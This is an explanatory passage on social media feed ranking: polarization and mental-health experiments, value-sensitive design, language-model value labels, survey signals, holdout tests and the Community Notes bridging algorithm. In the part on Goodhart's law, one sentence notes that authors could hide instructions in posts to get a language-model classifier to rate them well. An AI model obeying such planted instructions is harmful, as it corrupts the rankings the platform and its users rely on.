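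People who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment were slightly older and more educated than those who stayed with the default. The contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for differences like these, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

A shift towards conservative views is not in itself a harm, since people who already hold those views might say that those who shifted had learned something. But the experiment shows that a ranking can change political opinions without changing how warmly people feel towards the two parties, so a study that measured only polarization would have missed this effect.

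### What a null result leaves open

The null results make it harder to argue that engagement ranking is the main cause of polarization. If it were, one might expect three months without it to make a measurable difference. But the studies tested particular changes to particular feeds, and ranking could still matter in several ways.

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and the effects can cancel out. On Facebook, it showed people less incivility but more untrustworthy content. Suppose that seeing less incivility made people one degree warmer towards the other side, on a scale of 100, and seeing more untrustworthy content made them one degree colder. The experiment would show no effect, while a ranking that reduced both kinds of content might have a clear effect.

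The effects of past exposure can also persist, as they seem to have done on X. A person who has used an algorithmic feed for ten years still follows accounts it suggested and may still hold opinions it encouraged. Deactivating Facebook did reduce political polarization in a 2018 experiment cited by Gauthier and colleagues, perhaps because quitting also removes those accounts from view.

Experiments on individuals also leave the rest of the platform unchanged. If one user in a thousand gets a chronological feed, politicians and publishers still write for the other 999. If the platform changed everyone's ranking, angry posts might get less attention, and authors might write fewer of them. Milli and colleagues note that their own comparison has this limitation and understates the algorithm's effect if authors have already learned to write for it, because their posts make the chronological feed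 angrier as well.

Only one of these explanations, the persistence of followed accounts, has direct experimental support here, and only on one platform. The others are reasons to test different rankings, but they aren't evidence that the tests will succeed. Researchers have since run such tests, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a small reduction in affective polarization.

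### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

In his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, objected that most of the data are correlational and that studies have found small, mixed or no associations. *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, a 2023 report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, had similarly concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level, though it also described ways social media could harm or help individual teenagers.

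Researchers disagree partly about the direction of cause. Heavy social media use may make teenagers depressed, or depressed teenagers may turn to it more. Averages can also hide opposite effects, for instance if a feed helps an isolated gay teenager find friends but worsens a classmate's eating disorder. Haidt argues that studies of individuals find weak effects because the harm is partly collective. A girl who gives up Instagram alone may lose touch with her friends, but she might be better off if her whole class gave it up.

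Even if Haidt is right about social media, ranking may not be the cause. Most of this research measures how much time teenagers spend on social media or whether they use it at all. Using it can involve messages from friends, cruel comments, lost sleep and comparisons with other people's photos, and some of these would remain with a chronological feed. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and in some cases happier, but those experiments removed everything else along with the ranking. The X experiment changed only the feed and found no effect on well-being, but its participants were about 50 years old on average.

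## How does a stated value become part of a ranking formula?

A ranking formula works on numbers, so a platform that wants its feed to promote tolerance or health has to find a number to stand for that value. Measuring tolerance by counting insults will produce a different feed from measuring it by counting friendly exchanges between political opponents.

### Value-sensitive design

Designers can use value-sensitive design to think such choices through. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, divide it into three kinds of work:

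- In the conceptual work, designers ask whom the technology affects, which of their values are at stake and which of those values conflict. They also write a working definition of each value.
- In the empirical work, they use interviews, surveys and experiments to find out what people need, and whether people do what they say they do.
- In the technical work, they examine which values the existing technology helps or hinders, and then design something that supports the chosen ones better.

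An early project dealt with cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. The designers first defined informed consent. People must receive accurate information, understand it, be competent to decide, be free from pressure and have a clear chance to refuse. The designers then checked the two leading browsers against this definition and found that in 1999 both still accepted every cookie by default, as they had in 1995. So they redesigned one browser to list each cookie in a sidebar as a site set it. When they tried the design on users, they realised that people who face too many requests for consent start to answer without thinking, so they added minimal distraction to their definition.

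A system can affect people who never use it, such as a woman without an account whose photograph strangers are sharing. Value sensitive design requires designers to consider her, but it has no formula for weighing her privacy against other people's freedom to post. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) accept that the right balance is often not obvious, and they use "progress, not perfection" as their motto.

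### What companies have done

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) looked at how large recommender systems had been changed to serve various values, and found that designers commonly followed three steps. They noticed and named a bad outcome, developed a way to measure it, and used the measure to adjust the ranking.

The classic case is clickbait, headlines that promise more than the article delivers. Early recommender systems rewarded it because they favoured whatever people were most likely to click on. Once designers had named the problem, they looked for measures that were harder to game. Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back. Such simple measures missed a lot, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers on examples people had labelled as clickbait.

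A company can use a measure like this at three points. It can train the ranking model to reduce clickbait as well as to predict clicks. It can favour software changes that reduce clickbait in tests. Or it can leave the model alone and demote particular items as it assembles each feed.

Stray and colleagues criticize this practice as reactive. Companies often act only after a problem has become widespread, and building a new classifier takes months or years. Designers also tend to notice the problems that affect them and their friends. Fixing one problem can cause another. For example, a platform that switches from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for time spent may get less clickbait but more compulsive use. Companies have therefore done much of their work to build values into ranking after harm occurred, as with moderation, although a changed ranking can still prevent later cases.

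### Political diversity in a news service

The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues follows one value through the whole process. In its example, a news service wants its readers to understand several political perspectives and decides to recommend more varied articles. The example draws on the authors' experience of large platforms because companies publish little about this process.

This plan assumes that readers now see too little variety and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. The evidence on both points is mixed, so the team starts by looking for unintended consequences, in particular whether readers who encounter opposing views reject them and become more convinced of their own.

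Next, the team needs a metric for constructive disagreement. It asks human raters whether a set of articles contains constructive contributions from several perspectives, then trains a model to predict their answers. Counting left-wing and right-wing articles would be easier, but a page of insults from both sides would pass that test.

The team could use the result to change the page, for example by placing related articles with other viewpoints below each story. Changing the ranking instead is technically difficult because the usual formula scores one item at a time, while diversity is a property of the whole list. An article defending a new tax adds variety to a list of articles attacking the tax, but not to a list of articles defending it. There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 articles from 50, so the software can't score every possible list and needs a shortcut.

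Engineers then test the new ranking on past data and on a small group of users. If diversity rises but engagement falls, people inside the company have to negotiate whether the gain is worth the loss. If they keep the change, the team sets a guardrail, a limit on how far later software changes may reduce diversity. Without one, another team could undo the improvement by accident.

Finally, the team keeps checking that its model's ratings match those of human raters, and surveys readers to see whether they have become more tolerant. Only the survey measures the original goal, because the diversity score could rise without readers disliking their opponents any less.

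### Adding a value to three posts

The technical step is simpler when a single post can express the value, because engineers can add one more term to the usual sum:

new score = engagement score + λ × value label

The label measures how far a post supports or opposes the value, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much engagement the platform will give up for that value. In the earlier example, with a reply weight of 15, the friend's news (A) scored 0.25, the angry political post (B) 0.65 and the informative article (C) 0.135. Suppose the platform wants people to be well informed and civil, and its classifier gives A a label of 0, B a label of −1 and C a label of +1.

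| λ | A: friend's news | B: angry political post | C: informative article | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.135 | B, A, C |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.335 | B, C, A |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.435 | C, B, A |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.635 | C, A, B |

No pair of positive weights on likes and replies could rank the article first, but with the label included in the formula, it ranks first once the label's weight, λ, passes about 0.26. Because a like has a weight of 1, a label of +1 at a λ of 0.3 adds as much to the score as a 30-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like.

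The friend's news keeps the same score throughout, but it falls to last place at λ = 0.2 and stays there until λ exceeds 0.4. At λ = 0.3, a platform would promote the article at the expense of someone's contact with a friend, while still ranking the angry post above the friend's news. Whether that trade-off is good can't be calculated, so it matters who sets the weight.

### Eight antidemocratic attitudes

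The invented labels above came from nowhere. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, built real ones from a measure that political scientists already used in surveys. It covers eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party's supporters (partisan animosity)
- support for undemocratic practices
- approval of partisan violence
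- willingness to elect undemocratic candidates from one's own party
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have contact with the other side
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

The survey measures people's attitudes, but a ranking has to score posts, so the researchers judged how strongly each post would promote each attitude in its readers. Two of them rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 (absent) to 3 (strong) on each of the eight attitudes, then added up the ratings to give each post a total between 8 and 24. The two raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

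They then gave GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed, the same rating rules as instructions. On 200 posts set aside for the test, its totals differed from the human totals by 1.2 points on average. Alpha was 0.78, and the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the posts, was 0.75.

Agreement varied across the individual attitudes. Alpha was 0.81 for partisan animosity but −0.09 for support for undemocratic practices, slightly worse than chance. The researchers had given 99% of the posts a 1 on that attitude, so a program that always answered 1 would have matched them 99% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4. This barely affected the totals, which depend mostly on attitudes whose scores vary more from post to post.

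Jia and colleagues tested how the labels affected readers by randomly assigning 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of six versions of a mock political feed, or to no feed. Participants then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table shows how much warmer their ratings were than those of people who had read the feed ranked by engagement.

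| Feed | Reduction in coldness, in points |
|---|---|
| Antidemocratic posts ranked lower | 5.0 |
| Antidemocratic posts replaced | 4.5 |
| Antidemocratic posts blurred behind a warning | 3.2 (not significant) |
| Balanced between left and right | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Chronological | 4.8 |
| No feed | 8.1 |

In one experiment, ranking antidemocratic posts lower made people about a quarter of a standard deviation warmer toward the opposing party than ranking by engagement did, without reducing their satisfaction or the time they spent. But a chronological feed did just as well without any labels, so the experiment is better evidence against engagement ranking than for this value label. None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices, one of the attitudes the label is meant to capture.

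A second experiment, with 558 people, compared the human labels with GPT-4's and found that the model's mistakes made almost no difference to the result. Coldness towards the other party averaged 74.8 after the engagement feed, 69.0 after the feed that used human labels and 69.3 after the feed that used GPT-4's.

Both experiments measured feelings right after a few minutes of reading, and every post was political. Politics makes up much less of the feed on a real platform; Jia and colleagues cite estimates of 2% of posts on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. Researchers have since used the classifier in a field trial with people's own feeds.

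### Ranking by 19 values

Jia's team chose one value for everybody, but *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets each user choose from 19 basic values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

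A language model, GPT-4o, gives each post a label from 0 to 6 for every value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and the software ranks the posts by:

score = sum over the 19 values of (user's weight × post's label)

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, power to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser, rated 5 for caring and 0 for power, scores 5. A post about a boardroom coup, rated 1 for caring and 4 for power, scores −1. Posts with equal scores keep their order from X's "For You" feed. Apart from breaking these ties, engagement affects the order only indirectly, because X's engagement ranking had already selected the posts for that feed. A platform could also add engagement to the formula as another weighted term.

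The labels give a 0 for tradition both to posts that attack it and to posts that have nothing to do with it, so users can't directly ask to see fewer attacks on tradition.

The first experiment tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a value they held. Each of 141 American X users saw pairs of feeds made from their own posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value, and chose which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was about 90% for caring but only 47% for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others.

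In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one value later picked out their own feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed several did so 61.5% of the time. Changing still more values made no significant difference. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think people found it hard to keep several values in mind at once. The formula may also contribute. If someone turns up both tradition and independent thinking, a post can reach the top by expressing either, so the feed as a whole has no obvious character.

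Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order of posts was almost unrelated to X's. The average Kendall's tau between the two was 0.06. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.06 means the rankings agreed on 53% of pairs.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude from a tau near zero that current ranking does not reflect the values people want to see, but a random shuffle would also have a tau near zero, so the figure shows only that the feeds were ordered differently. Their analysis of the feeds' content is more informative. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's order, much as Bernstein and colleagues had argued about engagement ranking in general. The users' settings raised values concerned with other people's welfare far more than those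 concerned with personal success. However, people may admire a feed that they rarely open, and the experiments didn't test whether they would keep choosing this kind of feed.

### When the label misses the value

A value label is a proxy, and people may disagree about which label a post should get. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to label 5,211 posts from X for Schwartz's 19 values. One post said that not every disability is visible. Everyone who labelled it agreed that it expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility.

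Across all posts, the average rank correlation between two people's labels was only 0.20. This low correlation overstates the disagreement, because most labels are 0 and a small change to one can reorder the rest. Carelessness doesn't explain all of the differences, though, since for 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value themselves helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

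GPT-4o agreed with individual people even less, with a correlation of 0.165. Further training on posts that people had mostly agreed about raised this to 0.294, higher than the correlation between people. Also using each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334. Such personal labels suit a feed that each user controls, but are less useful to a platform that wants one standard for everybody.

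People agree more when the task is easier. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), pairs of people read short Russian texts and chose the main value in each from a list of ten. They still agreed only 62.4% of the time.

Raters can also agree on a label that fails to measure what it was meant to. Under the rules that Jia and colleagues used, emotion or exaggeration is enough to raise a post from 1 to 2 for partisan animosity, and again for support for undemocratic practices. The instructions for partisan violence, which Bernstein and colleagues reprint, contain the same rule. An angry post about a factory poisoning a river could therefore gain three points even if nothing in it opposes democracy. Jia and colleagues recognise this danger and say that anger may be an appropriate response to injustice.

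Authors also learn what a classifier rates highly. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people know that something important depends on it, as when teachers start teaching to the test. Whoever wrote the angry post might replace insults with insinuations, and other authors might add a chart to make their posts look informative. If the classifier is a language model, an author can use prompt injection, which here means hiding an instruction in the post to give it a good rating.

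These mistakes affect some groups more than others. Stray and colleagues noted in their 2021 review that classifiers for toxic language can misread remarks in ways that depend on race and gender. When members of minority groups have described and quoted abuse they received, platforms have sometimes treated their posts as hate speech. Measures of behaviour have similar flaws. If older people read more slowly, for example, dwell time will overestimate their satisfaction.

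A classifier's overall error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose 5% of posts are in a dialect that the classifier handles poorly, and it wrongly marks 10% of these as hostile but only 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is under 1.5%, but posts in the dialect are wrongly marked ten times as often as other posts.

Even with perfect labels, values would still conflict. Facebook changed its ranking to encourage conversation between friends and ended up spreading more misinformation, according to Bernstein and colleagues. A weighted sum also lets enough of one value make up for any lack of another. If a post gains 3 points for being informative and loses 1 for containing a threat, it still gains 2 points overall. If a platform considers threats unacceptable no matter how informative the post is, it needs a rule outside the sum.

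### Why a noisy label can still be useful

With these faults, most value labels couldn't justify removing posts. A label can be much less accurate than removal requires and still improve a ranking, because a mistake moves a post down some places in the feed and the benefit comes from the average over many posts.

Instead of deleting the posts flagged by the classifier in the earlier base-rate example, a platform could subtract λ from each one's score. The classifier flags 95% of harmful posts and 1% of harmless ones, so harmful posts lose an average of 0.95λ and harmless posts 0.01λ, which lowers harmful posts relative to the rest. Most of the flags are still wrong, and the platform penalises as many harmless posts as it would have deleted, but a viewer who is likely to want one of those posts may still see it.

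A ranking can also account for uncertainty about whether a post is harmful. It can subtract a little from the score of a post that is probably harmless and a lot from one that is almost certainly hostile, whereas a moderator has to decide whether each post stays up. The second experiment by Jia and colleagues supports the general point that a ranking can use uncertain judgments, since GPT-4's imperfect labels worked about as well as the human ones.

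This reasoning holds only if a demoted post keeps some of its readers. On X, about 50 of a few thousand candidates remain after scoring, so a penalty that moves a post from 45th place to 60th hides it from that viewer as completely as deletion would. If λ is large compared with the usual differences between scores, this will happen to most flagged posts, and their authors will lose their audience without a notice or a chance to appeal.

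The classifier's errors also have to be fairly random. Occasional misjudgments cost an author few readers over a year, but an author whose dialect the classifier misreads keeps losing readers who might have become followers.

Positive labels also cause a problem when software picks the 50 highest-scoring posts from thousands of candidates, because the selection includes posts that the classifier has overrated as well as posts that deserve a high label. Giving the label more weight helps the overrated posts more, and authors have a strong incentive to learn how to write them.

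Finally, a missed post matters more when a single reader can cause the harm. If someone publishes a woman's home address and urges people to attack her, ranking the post lower on average does little to protect her, because it only has to reach one person willing to attack her.

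## Which signals can replace or balance engagement?

Besides labelling the values a post expresses, a platform can use people's own judgements. It can ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, check whether people still use the service a year after a change, or favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. Engineers don't have to define tolerance or civility to use these signals, but somebody still has to choose the survey question, the length of the test, or which disagreements between users to consider.

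### Asking whether a post was worth someone's time

Facebook and Instagram ask some users whether a particular post was worth their time. Few people ever see the question, so the platform trains a model on the answers and uses it to predict what everyone else would have said. The prediction can then enter the ranking in the same way as the predicted chance of a like:

score = engagement score + w × predicted chance of a "yes"

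In the three-post example with a reply weight of 15, the friend's news (A) scored 0.25, the angry political post (B) 0.65 and the informative article (C) 0.135. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that the reader would call A or C worth their time, but only a 30% chance for B. With w set to 1.5, A scores 1.30, C 1.185 and B 1.10, so the angry post drops from first place to last. Unlike the civic label, a survey can raise the score of the friend's news, because readers may value it for reasons that no label covers.

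Platforms rarely publish what they learn from such surveys. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where academics and people from seven large platforms shared what they knew. Five of the platforms already used surveys about individual posts. One reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in the answers. If such predictions are well calibrated, they also vary only a fifth as much as the answers do, so predictions as far apart as 70% and 30% would be rare. The platform would have to give the signal a large weight for it to have much influence.

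The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between people's answers when asked whether a post made them angry and when asked whether it would make other people angry. Most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so one YouTube survey offered four favourable answers, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and only one unfavourable answer.

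A company can look for a survey question that produces the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Demoting posts that users call bad for the world is easier to defend than demoting posts that Facebook calls false.

People who answer surveys may also differ from those who ignore them. Suppose heavy users make up 20% of a platform and 8% of them answer, compared with 1% of light users. Two-thirds of the answers then come from heavy users. If 70% of heavy users and 40% of light users value a certain kind of post, the survey shows 60% approval, although the true figure is 46%. The platform can correct this by weighting each group by its size, but only if the light users who answer resemble those who don't. Engagement data have a similar bias,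 since a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement, but with a survey the platform can at least choose at random whom to ask.

The evidence that survey signals help is encouraging but thin. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with people continuing to use the service long term, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. What people say they want can also be one-sided. Milli and colleagues found that their simulated ranking based on stated preferences removed tweets from the other political side.

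Some users show what they don't want by hiding a post or asking to see less of something. Only a few percent of people on most platforms use these controls, but their choices are informative. When Facebook added a prediction of this negative feedback to its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, according to a 2022 internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

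### Why short tests mislead

Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Some changes look bad over that period but turn out well later.

Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or sensational. People watched 0.5% less three weeks later, but by the third month they were watching more than a comparison group without the change. Facebook ran the opposite experiment by removing some of the quality terms from the ranking, including those that demoted clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. A two-week test would probably have misled both companies about the long-term effect on engagement.

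For example, suppose a change immediately makes people spend 1% less time on an app, but also lowers the share of users who quit each month from 2% to 1.8%. After two weeks, total use is down by about 0.9%, and the engineers cancel the change. If they had kept it, total use would have caught up after about five months and been about 1.5% higher after a year.

A platform can detect slow effects with a holdout group, a set of users who don't receive the changes everyone else gets. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes that platforms start a new holdout group every year, keep its version of the service unchanged for at least 12 months and publish the results. The platform would compare how many people in each group still used the service every day after 1, 6 and 12 months, how they described their experience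 in surveys, and their scores on measures such as well-being. Both groups could still receive changes intended only to prevent immediate harm, such as the worsening of an eating disorder.

An outside auditor would check the comparison, because a company could make its current service look good by neglecting the old one, for instance by not retraining its models. Even an honest comparison would cover a year of changes, perhaps hundreds, so it couldn't identify which ones helped or harmed people.

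Retention is also an ambiguous measure of value. On the whole, engagement ranking does better on this measure. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of both reports, argues in Tech Policy Press' *ranking content on signals other than user engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it, but they could still be getting less than a different feed would give them. In Kleinberg's model, users leave only when their net benefit falls below zero, so they would keep using the "more tempting" feed, which gives them a benefit of 1, even though the original feed gave them 4.

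Surveys of well-being could reveal such a loss, but ranking changes rarely affect well-being or polarization by more than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 157,000 in each group for an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about changes intended to encourage meaningful interactions and found no difference in general well-being after six months. Platforms have had more success with narrower goals, such as reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers.

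### Approval from both sides

Surveys and retention usually measure what individual users want or do, and the platform then adds up the results. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn proposed considering who approves as well as how many people do. They call this bridging. Moehring and colleagues explain that its purpose is to make conflict between groups more constructive, not to eliminate it. One way to do this is to favour items that people on both sides of a divide approve of. A post with 300 likes from each party could then rank above one with 1,000 likes from a single party.

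An internal Facebook study from 2020 gives this idea some support. Comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to a uniform one.

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, which began on Twitter in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful. The algorithm selects notes to attach to already published posts and doesn't rank the posts themselves, so it is a form of moderation that depends on a carefully designed ranking rule.

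### How the Community Notes algorithm works

Contributors rate a note as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. At first, the platform used a simple majority rule, which lets the larger political side decide. It switched to bridging on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

The bridging model predicts every rating with this formula:

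predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- μ (mu) is a baseline that reflects how generous raters are in general.
- The rater intercept measures how generous this particular rater is.
- The rater factor and the note factor are positions on a scale of viewpoints. If they have the same sign, the predicted rating rises, and if they have opposite signs, it falls.
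- The note intercept measures how helpful people find the note after the model has allowed for everything else.

Nobody tells the software who is left-wing or right-wing. It adjusts all the intercepts and factors until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings, and people who rate notes alike end up with similar factors. It also penalises large values, five times as heavily for intercepts as for factors. If only one side likes a note, the factors can account for most of that approval, so the note's intercept stays low.

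To appear on a post, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, as well as passing some other checks. Suppose 160 left-wing raters, each with a factor of −1, and 40 right-wing raters, each with a factor of 1, rate two notes. The baseline is 0.3 and all the rater intercepts are 0. Leaving the penalty aside, the model gives these results:

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
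| Average rating from the left | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from the right | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average of all 200 ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Note P has the higher average because four-fifths of the raters are on the left, and everyone on the left loves it. But the factors account for the difference between the two sides. The formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. P's intercept is only 0.20, so X wouldn't show it. Q, which both sides like moderately, passes. Adding more left-wing raters would raise P's average but wouldn't help it pass.

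The penalty also makes the algorithm slow. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that it has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If equal numbers of people from each side rated Note Q, it would need 72 ratings to reach 0.40. Even a note that everybody called helpful would need 12. This keeps X from publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, about a third of the notes that failed only the intercept test would pass if they got more ratings of the same quality. But among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

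### Speed, coverage and effect

Twitter's own researchers evaluated the algorithm in 2022 and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, found that people rated the notes it favoured as more helpful and that these notes corrected false information better.

Later research confirms that published notes are usually accurate and reduce sharing. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system, cites studies in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate and reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Another study it cites found that notes reduced spread by an average of 62%.

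But most notes appear late. Laprevotte cites an average delay of 26 hours after the post, while posts get half of their direct reactions within about 24 minutes. For health misinformation, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to arrive and rating took another 7.2 hours. In the past, notes became visible after roughly 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note then cuts the remaining engagement by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of the total.

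Community notes don't seem to make the people they correct more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts received notes with users who wrote similar posts that didn't, and found no clear improvement in what the corrected users posted later.

Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. X publishes only about 9% of proposed Community Notes, and Meta, which has adopted a similar system, publishes about 6%. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that 93.1% of the false claims it examined on X about the November 2026 US midterm elections had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

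The requirement for agreement partly explains these gaps. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analyzed 213 million ratings and found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams, but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. Almost everyone wants a warning about a scam, but the two sides often disagree about what counts as misleading in an election, so bridging works least often on the most divisive topics.

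AI has made it easier to produce notes. X has allowed AI programs to propose them since September 2025, and by September 2026 the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86%. X's own AI writer now produces 52% of the notes that raters find helpful. People still decide which notes appear, so their time is now the scarce resource. Miller and colleagues point out that more than half of the undecided notes have fewer than 10 ratings, the effective minimum for publication.

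Changing the publication rule could help too. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, the proposed rule added 35,945 notes, and a broad sample of raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published. But for notes that both rules published, it saved a median of only 0.9 hours, so much of the delay must come from waiting for people to write and rate notes.

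### When agreement leaves people out

A note can win approval from both main political sides and still be unfair to a small group. Suppose 95% of raters, split evenly between left and right, approve of a misleading note about an ethnic minority, and the 5% who belong to that minority reject it. If the minority's members are also split between left and right, the note has broad support across the only divide the algorithm measures, so the algorithm can publish it.

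The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* raises this concern about countries where religion, language, ethnicity and caste divide people as much as party politics does. It recommends extreme caution there and advises Meta not to introduce notes during a crisis or protracted conflict. Some of the experts the Board consulted replied that the algorithm doesn't need to represent every division to be useful, because it only looks for limited areas of agreement.

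The problem also arises outside such countries. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second scale to the left-right one, which they interpret as trust in institutions, greatly improves predictions of how people rate notes on X. Two people may vote for the same party but disagree about whether to trust a public health agency. The researchers looked at heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

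Adding the second scale to the model wouldn't by itself get the divisive notes published, because their intercepts would stay low. X would have to decide what kind of agreement to require. If a note needed support across both divides, minorities on either scale would have more protection, but even fewer notes would appear. If support across one divide were enough, X could publish more notes on subjects such as vaccines, including some that people who distrust institutions reject.

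Small language groups face a different obstacle, a shortage of raters. X had published 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% overall. Greek notes get about half as many ratings as the typical note, and after Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for this, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.7%. The algorithm apparently doesn't treat Greek notes unfairly, so recruiting more Greek-speaking raters would do more good than changing the formula.

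An organised minority can also abuse the requirement for agreement. In simulations that the Oversight Board cites, bad raters could suppress particular helpful notes even when they made up only 5–20% of all raters. Meta told the Board that it monitors contributors for such behaviour and had not detected any coordinated manipulation.

### From notes to feeds

Ranking posts by bridging is harder than selecting notes. A note has one purpose, and raters say directly whether the note serves it well. People read posts for many reasons and rarely rate them, so a platform has to infer approval from likes or ask a model to predict it. Likes may mislead, because people on opposite sides can like the same ambiguous post for opposite reasons.

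A feed ranked by agreement could also become bland. It could favour a puppy video, which almost everybody likes, over a campaigner against an injustice that most people accept, who may at first appeal to only one side. Something similar may have happened with notes, since one organisation told the Oversight Board that roughly half of them dealt with "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle.

A platform can reduce this risk by comparing political posts only with each other, so that a thoughtful article on immigration competes with an angry one rather than with the puppy. It can also make bridging one of several terms in the score, leaving room for posts that one group values highly. This doesn't fully answer the campaigner's complaint, because any weight on cross-party approval puts unpopular causes at some disadvantage. But engagement ranking also favours some posts over others, and a campaigner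 who argues patiently may do better under bridging than in a feed that rewards anger. Stray and colleagues have since tested bridging rankers on people's own feeds, including one that replaced political posts with others likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

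## Does changing the ranking change people, and what does it cost the platform?

In two field trials during the 2024 US presidential election, reranking participants' feeds made participants slightly warmer towards their political opponents, by one or two points on a 100-point scale. Time spent on the platforms changed little, and in the larger trial time on X went up. But participants in that trial reported slightly worse experiences, and in a separate trial, hiding toxic posts left people more anxious and depressed.

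### Moving hostile posts up or down

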